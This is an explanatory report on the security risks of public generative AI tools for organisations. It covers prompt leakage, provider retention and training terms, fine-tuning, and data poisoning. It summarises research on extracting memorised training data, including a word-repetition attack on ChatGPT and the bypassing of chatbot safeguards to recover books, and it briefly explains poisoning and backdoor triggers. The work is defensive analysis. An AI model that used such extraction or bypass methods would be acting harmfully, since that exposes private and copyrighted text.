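# Secure use of public generative AI by organisations, and the security of training data

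## What is a public generative AI tool, and which data are at risk?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code, audio or video on request, using patterns from very large collections of existing material. Businesses and public bodies use it to summarise documents, draft letters, write code and answer questions. Staff who use such a tool may send confidential information to an outside company, and the tool's model may have learned from material that somebody tampered with. How serious these security risks are depends on who runs the tool, on what terms, and where the model's training material came from.

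### Public tools and enterprise tools

A public generative AI tool is a text, image or code generator that anyone can use through a website or app under the provider's standard terms. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The provider is the company that runs the service or trains the model behind it. An enterprise tool is a generative AI service that an organisation buys under a contract that sets how the provider stores, uses and protects the organisation's data. One company often offers both kinds.

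A personal subscription that an employee buys for work is still a public tool. ChatGPT Plus and ChatGPT Pro are paid personal plans, but OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* groups them with the free plan. On all three, OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user switches that off. On its business plans, OpenAI does not train on conversations by default.

For Australian public servants, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* sets out the distinction between public and enterprise tools. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025), the federal government's adviser on digital policy, announced this guidance in October 2025. The guidance warned staff that the two kinds of tool can look and feel alike, using two Microsoft products as an example. Microsoft 365 Copilot was an enterprise product that some agencies used, while Microsoft Copilot was a web-based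 public tool for individuals. An official could paste the same text into either and get much the same answer, but the two tools would protect that text quite differently.

This example became harder to apply in August 2026, when Microsoft started to combine the two apps, as Herrera reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (2026). People can now sign in to a single Copilot app with a personal account, a work account or both, and Microsoft states that data do not flow between the two sides. The protection depends on the account, so the app's name no longer shows which protection applies. With a work account, Microsoft applies what it calls enterprise data protection and does not use prompts or responses to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products. With a personal account, Microsoft applies its ordinary consumer terms.

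Users can tell which account is active in Microsoft's merged Copilot app by the background colour. Office Watch, an independent publication about Microsoft's office software, predicts in *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) that it will become easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake. This is plausible, though nobody has yet counted such mistakes. Employers would also have trouble noticing them. Microsoft logs prompts and responses in work accounts, and IT administrators can search those logs, but Office Watch reports that personal activity stays hidden from employers. That is a reasonable protection for staff, but it also means that a case file pasted into a personal chat leaves no trace in the logs the employer can read.

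Even with a work account, Copilot Chat's web searches fall under separate terms. When it searches the web, it sends a few words based on the prompt to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft does not link those searches to the user's account or organisation.

Some people use generative AI without opening a chatbot. Software companies build it into search engines, office programs and messaging services, "often without explicit user notification", as the DTA's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* puts it. An organisation that lists only the chatbots its staff visit will therefore miss some of the tools through which its information leaves.

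### How a model is made and used

The model is the part of the tool that produces the answer. For text it is usually a large language model, which Microsoft (2026) describes as a model trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequences. During training, a program takes a passage from the training data, such as "applicants may appeal within 28 days", shows the model the beginning and has it predict the next word. The program compares the prediction with the real word, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A large model has billions of parameters. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can write whole pages by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, and adding it to the text.

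Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this work, and usually uses text gathered from the web. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists three sources for the company's models: publicly available material on the internet, data from partner organisations, and information that its own researchers provide or generate. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Providers fine-tune their models before release so that the models answer questions and follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. Customers can fine-tune a model again on their own material, for example so that it writes in the style of their decision letters.

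Models memorise some passages from their training data, which means that their parameters allow them to reproduce those passages. In answers for users of its older consumer Copilot, Microsoft wrote that its models learn general relationships in language and do not store the original training data. It also described tests and filters meant to stop the models from reproducing that data inadvertently. These statements are compatible because a model can regenerate a sentence from a file without holding a copy of the file.

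People use the finished model by submitting prompts, which include any files they upload, and the reply is called the output. Each prompt is processed together with other text, such as earlier messages. In the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft sends the prompt, the conversation history and a set of standing instructions through filters for harmful content. The service then determines whether the request needs a web search and which model should respond, and that model uses both the prompt and the recent conversation. A confidential paragraph from earlier in the chat can therefore be processed again with a later, harmless question.

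Answering a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so what one person types does not affect the answers other users get unless the provider later trains on it. But the information has left the organisation once the provider receives it, even if no training follows.

### Information going out, tampered material coming in

An inspector at a hypothetical regional licensing authority uploads a 40-page complaint file to a public tool to get a summary. The file names the complainant, describes an illness and quotes the authority's legal advice. This is data leakage, which means that information reaches people or systems that were not meant to have it, and it can happen without an attacker. The summary is also confidential because the file is, and the DTA warns that the provider may receive outputs as well as inputs.

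Any data that staff can copy, photograph or upload into a public tool is at risk, including personal details, legal advice, unpublished decisions, source code and a supplier's prices. The risk depends mainly on the data, not the request. Asking a tool to summarise a published annual report is harmless, but asking it to summarise a complaint file is a breach. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that Australia's Department of Finance based its staff rules on this principle, so the classification of the data determines which tool a person may use, whatever the task.

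Risk also runs in the opposite direction, from the outside world into the model. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Suppose a manufacturer of faulty gas heaters publishes web pages claiming that its heaters are exempt from inspection, and a provider collects those pages for pretraining. If the inspector later asks a chatbot about the rules, the answer may be wrong, and nothing on the screen would show why. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger, so the model gives normal answers in ordinary tests. The European standards body ETSI treats all public training data as possibly poisoned. In its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI says developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training,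 "if at all".

Leakage and poisoning need different defences because different people cause them at different times. The inspector leaks the file in seconds, from inside the authority, and the authority's own rules and software could have stopped the upload. A poisoner tampers with a dataset that the authority has never seen, perhaps long before the authority chose the tool. Leakage exposes the authority's secrets, whereas poisoning means that neither the authority nor any other customer of the same model can rely on its answers.

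The two problems overlap when a prompt becomes training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. Microsoft's older consumer Copilot worked similarly for many users. Microsoft's privacy settings page for the app that replaced it lists no control for training, so it is unclear whether Microsoft stopped training on conversations or only removed the control.

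If a provider does train on conversations, it may use the inspector's questions about the complaint to train a later version of the model, which could then memorise a passage and reproduce it in someone else's output. Several things could prevent this, since the user may have opted out, the provider may remove names, or the model may not memorise the passage.

If a provider trains its model on users' conversations, those users, including malicious ones, also write part of its training data. ETSI suggests that developers limit how fast outsiders can query a model through a programming interface, partly to stop an attacker from overwhelming the model's defences and poisoning it quickly. It also requires developers to run new checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback.

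### Using a tool, fine-tuning a model, assembling training data

How much of this an organisation can control depends on how much of the tool it builds. The licensing authority could use a finished tool, fine-tune a model on its own records, or assemble the training data for a model of its own. Public bodies do consider the more ambitious options. The WA Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools developed for internal Government use* (2025) covers tools that Western Australian public sector agencies develop, whether from scratch or from existing commercial models.

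As long as the authority only uses a finished tool, it has a good deal of control over the data its staff enter. It can choose the tool, negotiate the contract, make staff sign in with work accounts, train them, and block uploads of certain files. It has almost no control over the data used to train the model, because the provider chose the pretraining data and did the fine-tuning. The authority can only ask for evidence of how carefully the provider did this, test the tool on questions whose answers it knows, and keep people checking the output. This remains true if the authority connects an enterprise tool to its document store, because the tool reads records when someone asks a question, as if the user had pasted them into the prompt, and the model's parameters do not change.

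Now suppose the authority fine-tunes a model on 20,000 past complaint files so that it drafts replies in the house style. The authority can choose which files to include, remove names and medical details first, and restrict who may edit the collection. However, fine-tuning also creates a new way for the data to leak. Only the complaints team can open the files in the document store, but if the model memorises parts of them, anyone in the authority who can use the model may be able to extract those parts, because file permissions do not apply to the model's parameters. If the authority uses a provider's fine-tuning service, it also sends all 20,000 files outside the organisation at once, so the contract matters even more than it did for single prompts.

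An organisation cannot assume that the text in its own records is trustworthy. Applicants, complainants and their lawyers wrote much of what is in those 20,000 files. Someone who knew that the authority trained on its correspondence could write to it in order to influence the model. The authority can select its own files carefully, but it also inherits whatever the model learned from the provider's pretraining data, which it did not select.

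In the most ambitious version, the authority trains a small language model from scratch. Microsoft uses that term for models trained on smaller, more focused datasets. The authority collects statutes, court rulings, other regulators' decisions and a few public datasets, adds its own archive, and runs everything on its own machines, so prompts need never leave the building. It can also inspect every source and record its provenance, meaning where the data came from and what was done to them. But it must do all the work of keeping out tampered material, even though other people own and can change the pages it collects, and few organisations of 500 people will have specialists to spare for that.

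The ways of working also overlap. Inspectors at an authority with its own model can still reach public tools through a web browser, and may go back to them when the internal model gives a poor summary. Building a model gives the authority more control over training data, but it still needs to control prompts.

### Developer, system operator, data custodian, end-user

ETSI names four relevant roles that make it easier to assign responsibility. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys or maintains a model or system within its own infrastructure. The term includes contractors who do this for a client. A data custodian controls permissions for the data that a model or system uses, and looks after the data's integrity. An end-user is anyone who uses the system, including employees and consumers. One organisation can hold several roles, and one system can have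 several data custodians.

The table applies those definitions to the licensing authority. The allocation is an interpretation, and a contract may divide the work differently.

| What the authority does | Developer | System operator | Data custodian | End-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets staff use a public tool | Provider | Provider | Provider for training data; authority for files that staff might upload | Staff |
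| Buys an enterprise tool | Provider | Authority, often with the provider or a contractor | Provider for training data; authority for records the tool can read | Staff |
| Fine-tunes a model on its records | Provider for the original model; authority for the adapted one | Authority, perhaps with the provider | Provider for pretraining data; authority for its records | Staff |
| Assembles its own training data | Authority | Authority | Authority, alongside the owners of outside sources | Staff |

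Organisations are most likely to overlook the change that comes with fine-tuning. Adapting a model makes an organisation a developer, so the authority takes on a developer's duties as soon as it trains a model on its complaint files, even if its managers still see it as a customer. Those duties include keeping an audit trail of datasets and assessing security before release. As data custodian, the authority must also ensure that the system is used in a way that suits the sensitivity of the data behind it. For the complaint files, that would mean asking whether all 500 staff should have access to the model.

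ETSI gives end-users few duties. It created the category mainly because it expects the other parties to inform and protect them. But end-users are among those who must protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, so the inspector with the complaint file is partly responsible too.

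## What happens to information typed into a public AI tool?

The licensing authority's inspector has uploaded the 40-page complaint file to a public tool from a personal account to get a summary. The provider can keep both the file and the summary for three days to several years. How long depends on the provider, on a few settings the inspector may never have opened, and on whether a safety filter or a human reviewer flagged the conversation.

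Most of what follows comes from the companies' own pages. Google dates its consumer notice 29 June 2026, and OpenAI dates its business commitments 8 January 2026. Most of the help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft show no date, so their terms are given here as they stood in late 2026. These are all the companies' own promises, and customers cannot see for themselves whether data has been deleted.

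### The path of the complaint file

The file first travels across the internet in encrypted form, so anyone who intercepts it gets unreadable data. Anthropic encrypts consumer conversations in transit and in storage, and OpenAI commits to doing the same for business customers. Encryption protects the text from outsiders but not from the provider, whose computers have to decrypt the file before a model can summarise it.

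Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists other information the company collects along with the file, including the user's general location, internet address, device type and browser, and everything Gemini generates in reply. Even a prompt that never mentions the licensing authority may therefore be traceable to it.

The provider then runs automated safety checks, and a flag can change how long it keeps the file. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag a breach of the usage policy, and the safety scores for up to seven years. A complaint that describes a poisoning or a violent threat could conceivably trigger a flag even though the inspector did nothing wrong.

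The conversation then goes into the inspector's chat history, where anyone who can sign in to the account can read it. ChatGPT keeps saved chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them. The uploaded file may remain even after that. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete files from it that were saved to the account's Library. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, "in the US and around the world".

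People at the provider may also read it. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to view consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs every access. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, read a subset of chats and suggest better answers. Anthropic blocks its employees from accessing consumer conversations by default, except to enforce its usage policy or review feedback that the user chose to share. If the user allows training, a small number of people involved in training may also have access, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

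Google and Anthropic both detach conversations from the user's account before certain kinds of review. This protects an inspector who pastes in a complaint file more than the complainant, whose name and illness are still in the text. Anthropic also uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but still advises users to be careful with health records and confidential business documents. Google and OpenAI tell people not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

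Suppose the inspector realises the mistake the next morning and deletes the chat. A ChatGPT chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company keeps it for legal or security reasons or has already removed its link to the account. Anthropic also deletes chats within 30 days, except for flagged material. If a human reviewer has already handled a Gemini chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years even if the user deletes the chat, and the inspector cannot see whether a reviewer has handled it.

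Changing the training setting the next morning is a weaker remedy. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, so it would not cover the previous day's upload. Anthropic's opt-out also covers old chats, but only for future training. It does not remove data from a training run already in progress or from a finished model.

### What the consumer terms allow

Like OpenAI, Google may train on personal conversations, in its case while the Keep Activity setting is on. Anthropic used to exclude consumer chats from ordinary model training, but changed this policy in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. TechCrunch reported at the time that the pop-up's training switch was already set to "on", so a user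 who clicked through quickly would have agreed to the training.

Microsoft lets users of the older consumer version of Copilot choose separately whether it can train on their typed and spoken conversations. DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services, reports that Microsoft automatically excludes some users from training, including people who are not signed in and people in Brazil, South Korea and a few other countries.

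| Consumer service | Training on chats | How to stop it | Normal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro; undated) | On by default | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| Google (Gemini; 29 June and 15 July 2026) | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Switch off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
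| Anthropic (Claude Free, Pro, Max; undated) | If the user allows it | Switch off model improvement, or use an incognito chat | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training systems if the user allows training |
| Microsoft (older consumer Copilot; undated) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Switch off both training settings | 18 months unless the user deletes earlier |

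Opting out of training has exceptions, and feedback buttons are probably the easiest one to trigger by accident. If the inspector has opted out but clicks "thumbs down" because the summary missed a date, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the complaint file. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years after similar feedback, and may train on it. Even with Keep Activity off, when a user submits feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of preceding chats, including any files in them, and keeps what its teams review for up to three years.

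Safety work is another exception. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use flagged conversations to train the models its safety team works with, even if the user has opted out of ordinary training. Google's human reviewers may look at chats to protect the service even when Keep Activity is off. Microsoft may still use conversations for advertising, security and general product improvement after a user opts out of training.

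### What changes under a business contract

All four companies leave business data out of training by default. OpenAI trains on it only if the customer opts in, and Anthropic only if the customer joins its Development Partner Program. Google's terms dated 26 May 2026 bar it from training on customer content, or having people review it, without the customer's permission.

Google keeps an organisation's Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, the same as a private person's. However, the organisation's administrators can choose another period, and the contract requires Google to follow their instructions.

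| Business service | Training | Normal retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (8 January 2026) | Off by default | The customer sets it on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare |
| Google (Workspace; 26 May 2026) | Only with permission | Gemini app: 3, 18 or 36 months, with 18 as the default; side panel in Gmail and Docs: from 90 days to indefinitely |
| Anthropic (Claude for Work; undated) | Only if the customer joins a partner programme | Until somebody deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
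| Microsoft (Copilot with a work account; 2026) | Not for foundation models | The employer's own retention rules |

Business terms have exceptions too. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, flagged chats have a two-year limit and feedback is kept for five years, as under the consumer terms. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months but does not use it to train the models behind its business tools. OpenAI may run any business data through automated safety tools, according to a passage in *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

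A business account also gives the employer access to conversations. In May 2026 ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's business terms. The old terms allowed only end users to view their conversations, but the new terms allow workspace administrators to view, export and delete them. The change probably applies to ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, because it replaces a rule OpenAI published for that plan when it was called ChatGPT Team. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that ordinary members still cannot browse each other's chats, though a workspace owner can export a member's data where that option is available. This access is mostly useful to the authority, since somebody can find out what the inspector uploaded, but whoever administers the AI tool may also be able to read a file restricted to the complaints team.

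Organisations with stricter needs can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. This option is mostly available for the API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic ordinarily keep API data for up to 30 days.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. The company therefore wanted to keep traffic for 30 days. Staff can read it only through a controlled process, for instance after an automatic flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

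Many customers objected to the retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. Anthropic responded with a system that will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. However, the headline overstates the change. In Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose latest entries date from 9 November 2026, 30-day retention is still the default. Eligible customers may have zero retention for a limited time, and Anthropic can withdraw it. An organisation that negotiated zero retention for an older model may therefore not have it for the newest one.

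### Other ways the file could get out

Reading by provider staff is the only route to disclosure that the companies describe as part of normal operations. These staff are bound by confidentiality, so a reviewer who sees the complaint file will most likely do nothing with it. But disclosing legal advice or medical details to a reviewer may itself breach the authority's duties.

A security failure at the provider could expose many customers' conversations at once. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats in plain text. How much an intruder could take depends partly on how long the provider keeps conversations.

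Users sometimes publish a conversation by creating a link to it. In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google's search results included about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. The users had ticked a box that made the links discoverable, possibly without understanding it, and OpenAI soon removed the option. In ChatGPT Business, only members of the same workspace can open shared chats. Sharing can be less obvious in Gemini, where users can build small apps with a feature called Canvas. Google warns that an app's creator can see whatever other people enter into the app and save it elsewhere.

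A court can stop a provider from deleting users' conversations, as happened in 2025 in a copyright case that The New York Times and other plaintiffs had brought against OpenAI. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), by OpenAI's chief operating officer, gives the company's side. The order required OpenAI to keep consumer and API conversations indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. It covered the free and personal plans and ChatGPT Team, which businesses paid for, but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention.

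OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. When Lightcap updated the page on 22 October, OpenAI still held some data from April to September of that year, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If an Australian inspector had deleted a chat in June 2025, the text might still have existed in a locked archive that autumn. Lightcap said OpenAI was not giving this archive to anyone. In January 2026, however, a federal judge upheld a separate order in the same litigation requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

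Somebody who steals the inspector's password can sign in and read the chat history, which on ChatGPT may go back years. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found ChatGPT logins in data stolen from about 101,000 infected devices. Business accounts are also at risk. Willing reports that Anthropic told its customers that some of the misuse behind its 30-day rule involved stolen enterprise credentials.

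### How a model comes to reproduce a passage

The remaining way the file's contents could leak is through a later model that has memorised part of them. People tend to raise this risk first, and researchers have studied it closely.

Each time a passage occurs in the training data, training adjusts the model's parameters to make that wording more likely. A passage that occurs once gets one such adjustment among billions of others that mostly favour different wording, while a passage that occurs 500 times gets 500. To reproduce a passage word for word, the model must get every token (a word or piece of a word) right, so the probabilities multiply. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing 50 in a row is about one in a quadrillion (0.5 to the power of 50). At 0.9 per token the chance is about 0.5%, and at 0.99 it is about 60%. Repetition therefore has a large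 effect, because modest increases in the probability of each token make a practically impossible passage likely.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data roughly 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates before training considerably reduced how often models reproduced training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models memorised more of the same data.

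### The extraction experiments

The first well-known attack on a large language model dates from 2021. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2. They selected 1,800 that showed statistical signs of memorisation, such as being unusually easy for the model to predict, and checked them against the training data. They confirmed 604 memorised passages, some of which contained names, phone numbers and email addresses.

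A few of those passages came from a single document, but they were often repeated many times within it. In one test, the largest version of GPT-2 memorised a web address that occurred 33 times on one page. The inspector's file could contain similar repetition if the complainant's name and case number are in the header of all 40 pages.

GPT-2 was a research model that continued text, whereas OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT to behave as an assistant, and it seldom reproduced training data in ordinary conversation. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this fine-tuning had hidden what the model had memorised without removing it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually produced other text, some of it verbatim from the web. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than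 10,000 distinct passages, which they verified against about nine terabytes of public web text. OpenAI then blocked this method.

More recent work has focused on books, partly because of the copyright lawsuits. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested models that anyone can download, which let them calculate the probability of each passage directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, meaning it would reproduce 50-token excerpts from that share of the text at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. Harry Potter is quoted all over the web, so the model probably saw many of its sentences repeatedly.

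Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They gave each system the opening of a book, asked it to continue and, if that worked, kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% and Grok 3 returned 70.3% without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 took much longer to bypass and stopped after returning 4%. Providers have since replaced all four models, so the individual scores are a poor guide to today's products. But the results show that a commercial model's filters do not reliably block text the model has memorised.

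### Would a file pasted once resurface?

None of these experiments tried to recover a document from a user's chat. Outsiders would find it very hard to do this systematically, because they have no copy of the conversations a provider trained on and could not tell whether a complaint the model produced was memorised or invented. The likelihood of recovering such a document has to be estimated from what is known about other text, and most of that evidence suggests it is low.

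The closest evidence is *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models from scratch after planting texts such as invented biographies in the training data. Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the dataset. A password that occurred once in a small dataset was easier to recover than the same password in a large one. A model would therefore memorise very little of a single complaint file among trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

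However, providers may use conversations for fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and fine-tuning may repeat each example several times. *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that openly available models reproduce examples from this later training, so the risk is not zero. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce it by trying to remove personal information before training, but neither company has published by how much.

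Even if a model memorised the sensitive parts of the complaint, someone would still have to enter a prompt that made the model reproduce them, and then recognise them as real. A stolen password or a carelessly shared link exposes the whole document in one step. For a document pasted once, the authority has more reason to worry about those routes, and about ordinary review by provider staff, than about memorisation.

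That ranking is less reassuring for text that many people paste. If 200 employees put the same confidential template into personal accounts, or developers keep submitting code that contains the same access key, the provider may collect hundreds of copies. Removing exact duplicates might not catch them, because each copy sits in a different conversation.

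## How often do staff expose sensitive information, and with what results?

In surveys, between a quarter and three quarters of employees say they use shadow AI, meaning AI tools their employer has not approved for work. It is harder to tell how often they enter confidential information, and harder still to tell whether this harms anyone.

### What employees report

The highest figure, 71%, comes from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. It is the share of employees who had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, among 2,003 in the UK surveyed for Microsoft by the polling company Censuswide in October 2025. Microsoft adds that 51% "continue to do so every week", but does not make clear whether that means 51% of all employees or of those who had ever used such tools. If it means the latter, about 36% of employees were weekly users. A warning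 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cites this survey.

The respondents had used consumer tools to write messages (49%), to draft reports and presentations (40%) and for finance-related tasks (22%). Any of these tasks could involve confidential material, but Microsoft does not report how many people entered such material. Someone who asked a chatbot to shorten a polite email counts the same as the inspector who uploaded the complaint file. The word "unapproved" is also imprecise. When asked why they used these tools, 28% said their company provided no approved option. In such a company, almost any use of AI would count as unapproved, even if nobody had forbidden it.

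*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives lower figures from a survey by Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal and professional information. Among government professionals, 27% said they used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals across all industries. Butler gives neither the sample size nor the exact question, so it is hard to tell how far public servants differ from Microsoft's respondents. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because "have used" includes people who tried a tool once and "use" does not. For a licensing authority with 500 staff, the two surveys would imply that between 135 and 355 people use or have used unsanctioned AI tools.

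Only one of the surveys asked directly about sensitive information. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and CybSafe, which sells software for improving staff's security habits, polled 6,500 people in seven countries for their 2025–2026 report. According to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, 43% said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

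That headline refers to workers, but Butler describes the 43% as a share of AI users, which fits the rest of the survey better. Nearly two thirds of the respondents used AI, so 43% of users would be about 28% of everyone polled. ASIS International also reports that people shared internal documents (50%), client data (44%) and financial data (42%). Since 50% is more than 43%, these must be percentages of the people who had shared something. If so, about one respondent in eight had given client data to an AI tool.

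The respondents decided for themselves what was sensitive. One might count an internal newsletter, while another might leave out a complaint file because it no longer contained the complainant's name. Most had little guidance, as 58% of the AI users had received no training on the security or privacy risks.

### What monitoring software records

Employers can also measure what leaves their computers, without relying on people's memory and honesty. The best-known measurements are in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon. It covers November 2024 to October 2025 and combines data from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and others. According to CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*, the security company Keep Aware contributed records of web browser activity.

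The report's most quoted AI figure is that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly describes this as the use of "unapproved 'shadow AI'" tripling to 45%. The report's wording, quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), is "regular users of AI (authorized or not)". The 45% therefore includes people who use an approved tool as their employer intended, and some of the increase presumably comes from employers introducing such tools.

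Verizon also measured shadow AI more directly, finding that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on their work devices. If that percentage applies to the regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly used AI through an account their employer did not control. This is close to the Thomson Reuters results, although the two studies count different things. Neither of Verizon's figures covers private phones or home computers, so the true share is probably higher.

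National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #493* (2026) describes the 67% as people who use non-corporate *tools*. But a non-corporate account can also be a personal login to an approved product, as with Microsoft's merged Copilot app.

Verizon also analysed records from data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive information leaving an organisation and warns the user or blocks the transfer. In these records, shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Kiteworks' *Employees Exporting Internal Data via Shadow AI* reports 858,440 events involving uploads to generative AI tools. Source code was by far the most common material, followed by structured data, such as tables. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations.

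Hundreds of thousands of alerts show that staff often try to upload material their employers want to protect, but calculating a rate would also require the number of employees monitored or the total number of prompts. A developer who pastes the same file 20 times may set off 20 alerts. Some alerts will be false, and others will record uploads that the software stopped. The ranking may also reflect what the software recognises most easily, since source code is easier to identify than a paragraph of legal advice, which looks much like other text.

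The internet infrastructure and security company Akamai (2026) reports that nearly half of AI use in businesses bypasses corporate security. This is a share of use, not of staff, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Related products or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | UK employees who have used unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% | Microsoft sells enterprise AI tools |
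| Butler | Professionals who use unsanctioned AI | 27% in government, 34% overall | Thomson Reuters sells AI tools for professionals |
| ASIS International | AI users who shared sensitive work information without their employer's knowledge | 43% | CybSafe sells software for managing staff behaviour |
| Verizon | Employees who regularly use any AI on work devices | 45% | Verizon sells security services |
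| Akamai | AI use that bypasses corporate security | Nearly half | Akamai sells software that controls AI use in browsers |

Each of these results involves a company that could gain business from worried employers. This probably affects which figures appear in headlines and what advice accompanies them, though it does not make the figures false. The head of Microsoft's UK business used the survey to argue that "only enterprise-grade AI" offers both the functions employees want and the security organisations need. Akamai publishes research on the dangers of unmonitored AI use and bought LayerX, whose product monitors that use in any browser.

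Given these studies, a large employer can reasonably assume that a quarter or more of its staff use AI outside its control, and that some of them have entered confidential material. None of the studies measures how many confidential documents an average employee discloses in a year, or what share of prompts contain one.

### From survey answers to reported breaches

Official breach reports suggest a much smaller problem. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in *Caution* (2024) that it had recently received "several" reports of employees sharing personal data with chatbots. It says Dutch organisations reported about 38,000 data breaches of all kinds in 2024 and more than 44,000 in 2025.

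Much of the gap is easy to explain. Employers cannot report disclosures they never notice, and the survey's 43% had shared information without their employer's knowledge. European law also lets organisations leave a breach unreported if it is unlikely to put people at risk. The reports cover only personal data, so they would usually exclude leaks of source code, the most common material in Verizon's records. The authority nevertheless takes the issue more seriously than it did. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026) has a chapter on how AI increases the risks of phishing and data leaks.

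Two of the Dutch reports describe mistakes similar to the inspector's. According to Computable, patients' medical data from a doctor's practice ended up in a chatbot, and a telecommunications company employee entered a file that included customers' addresses. The Dutch authority found that employees in such cases often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

### What happened in the known cases

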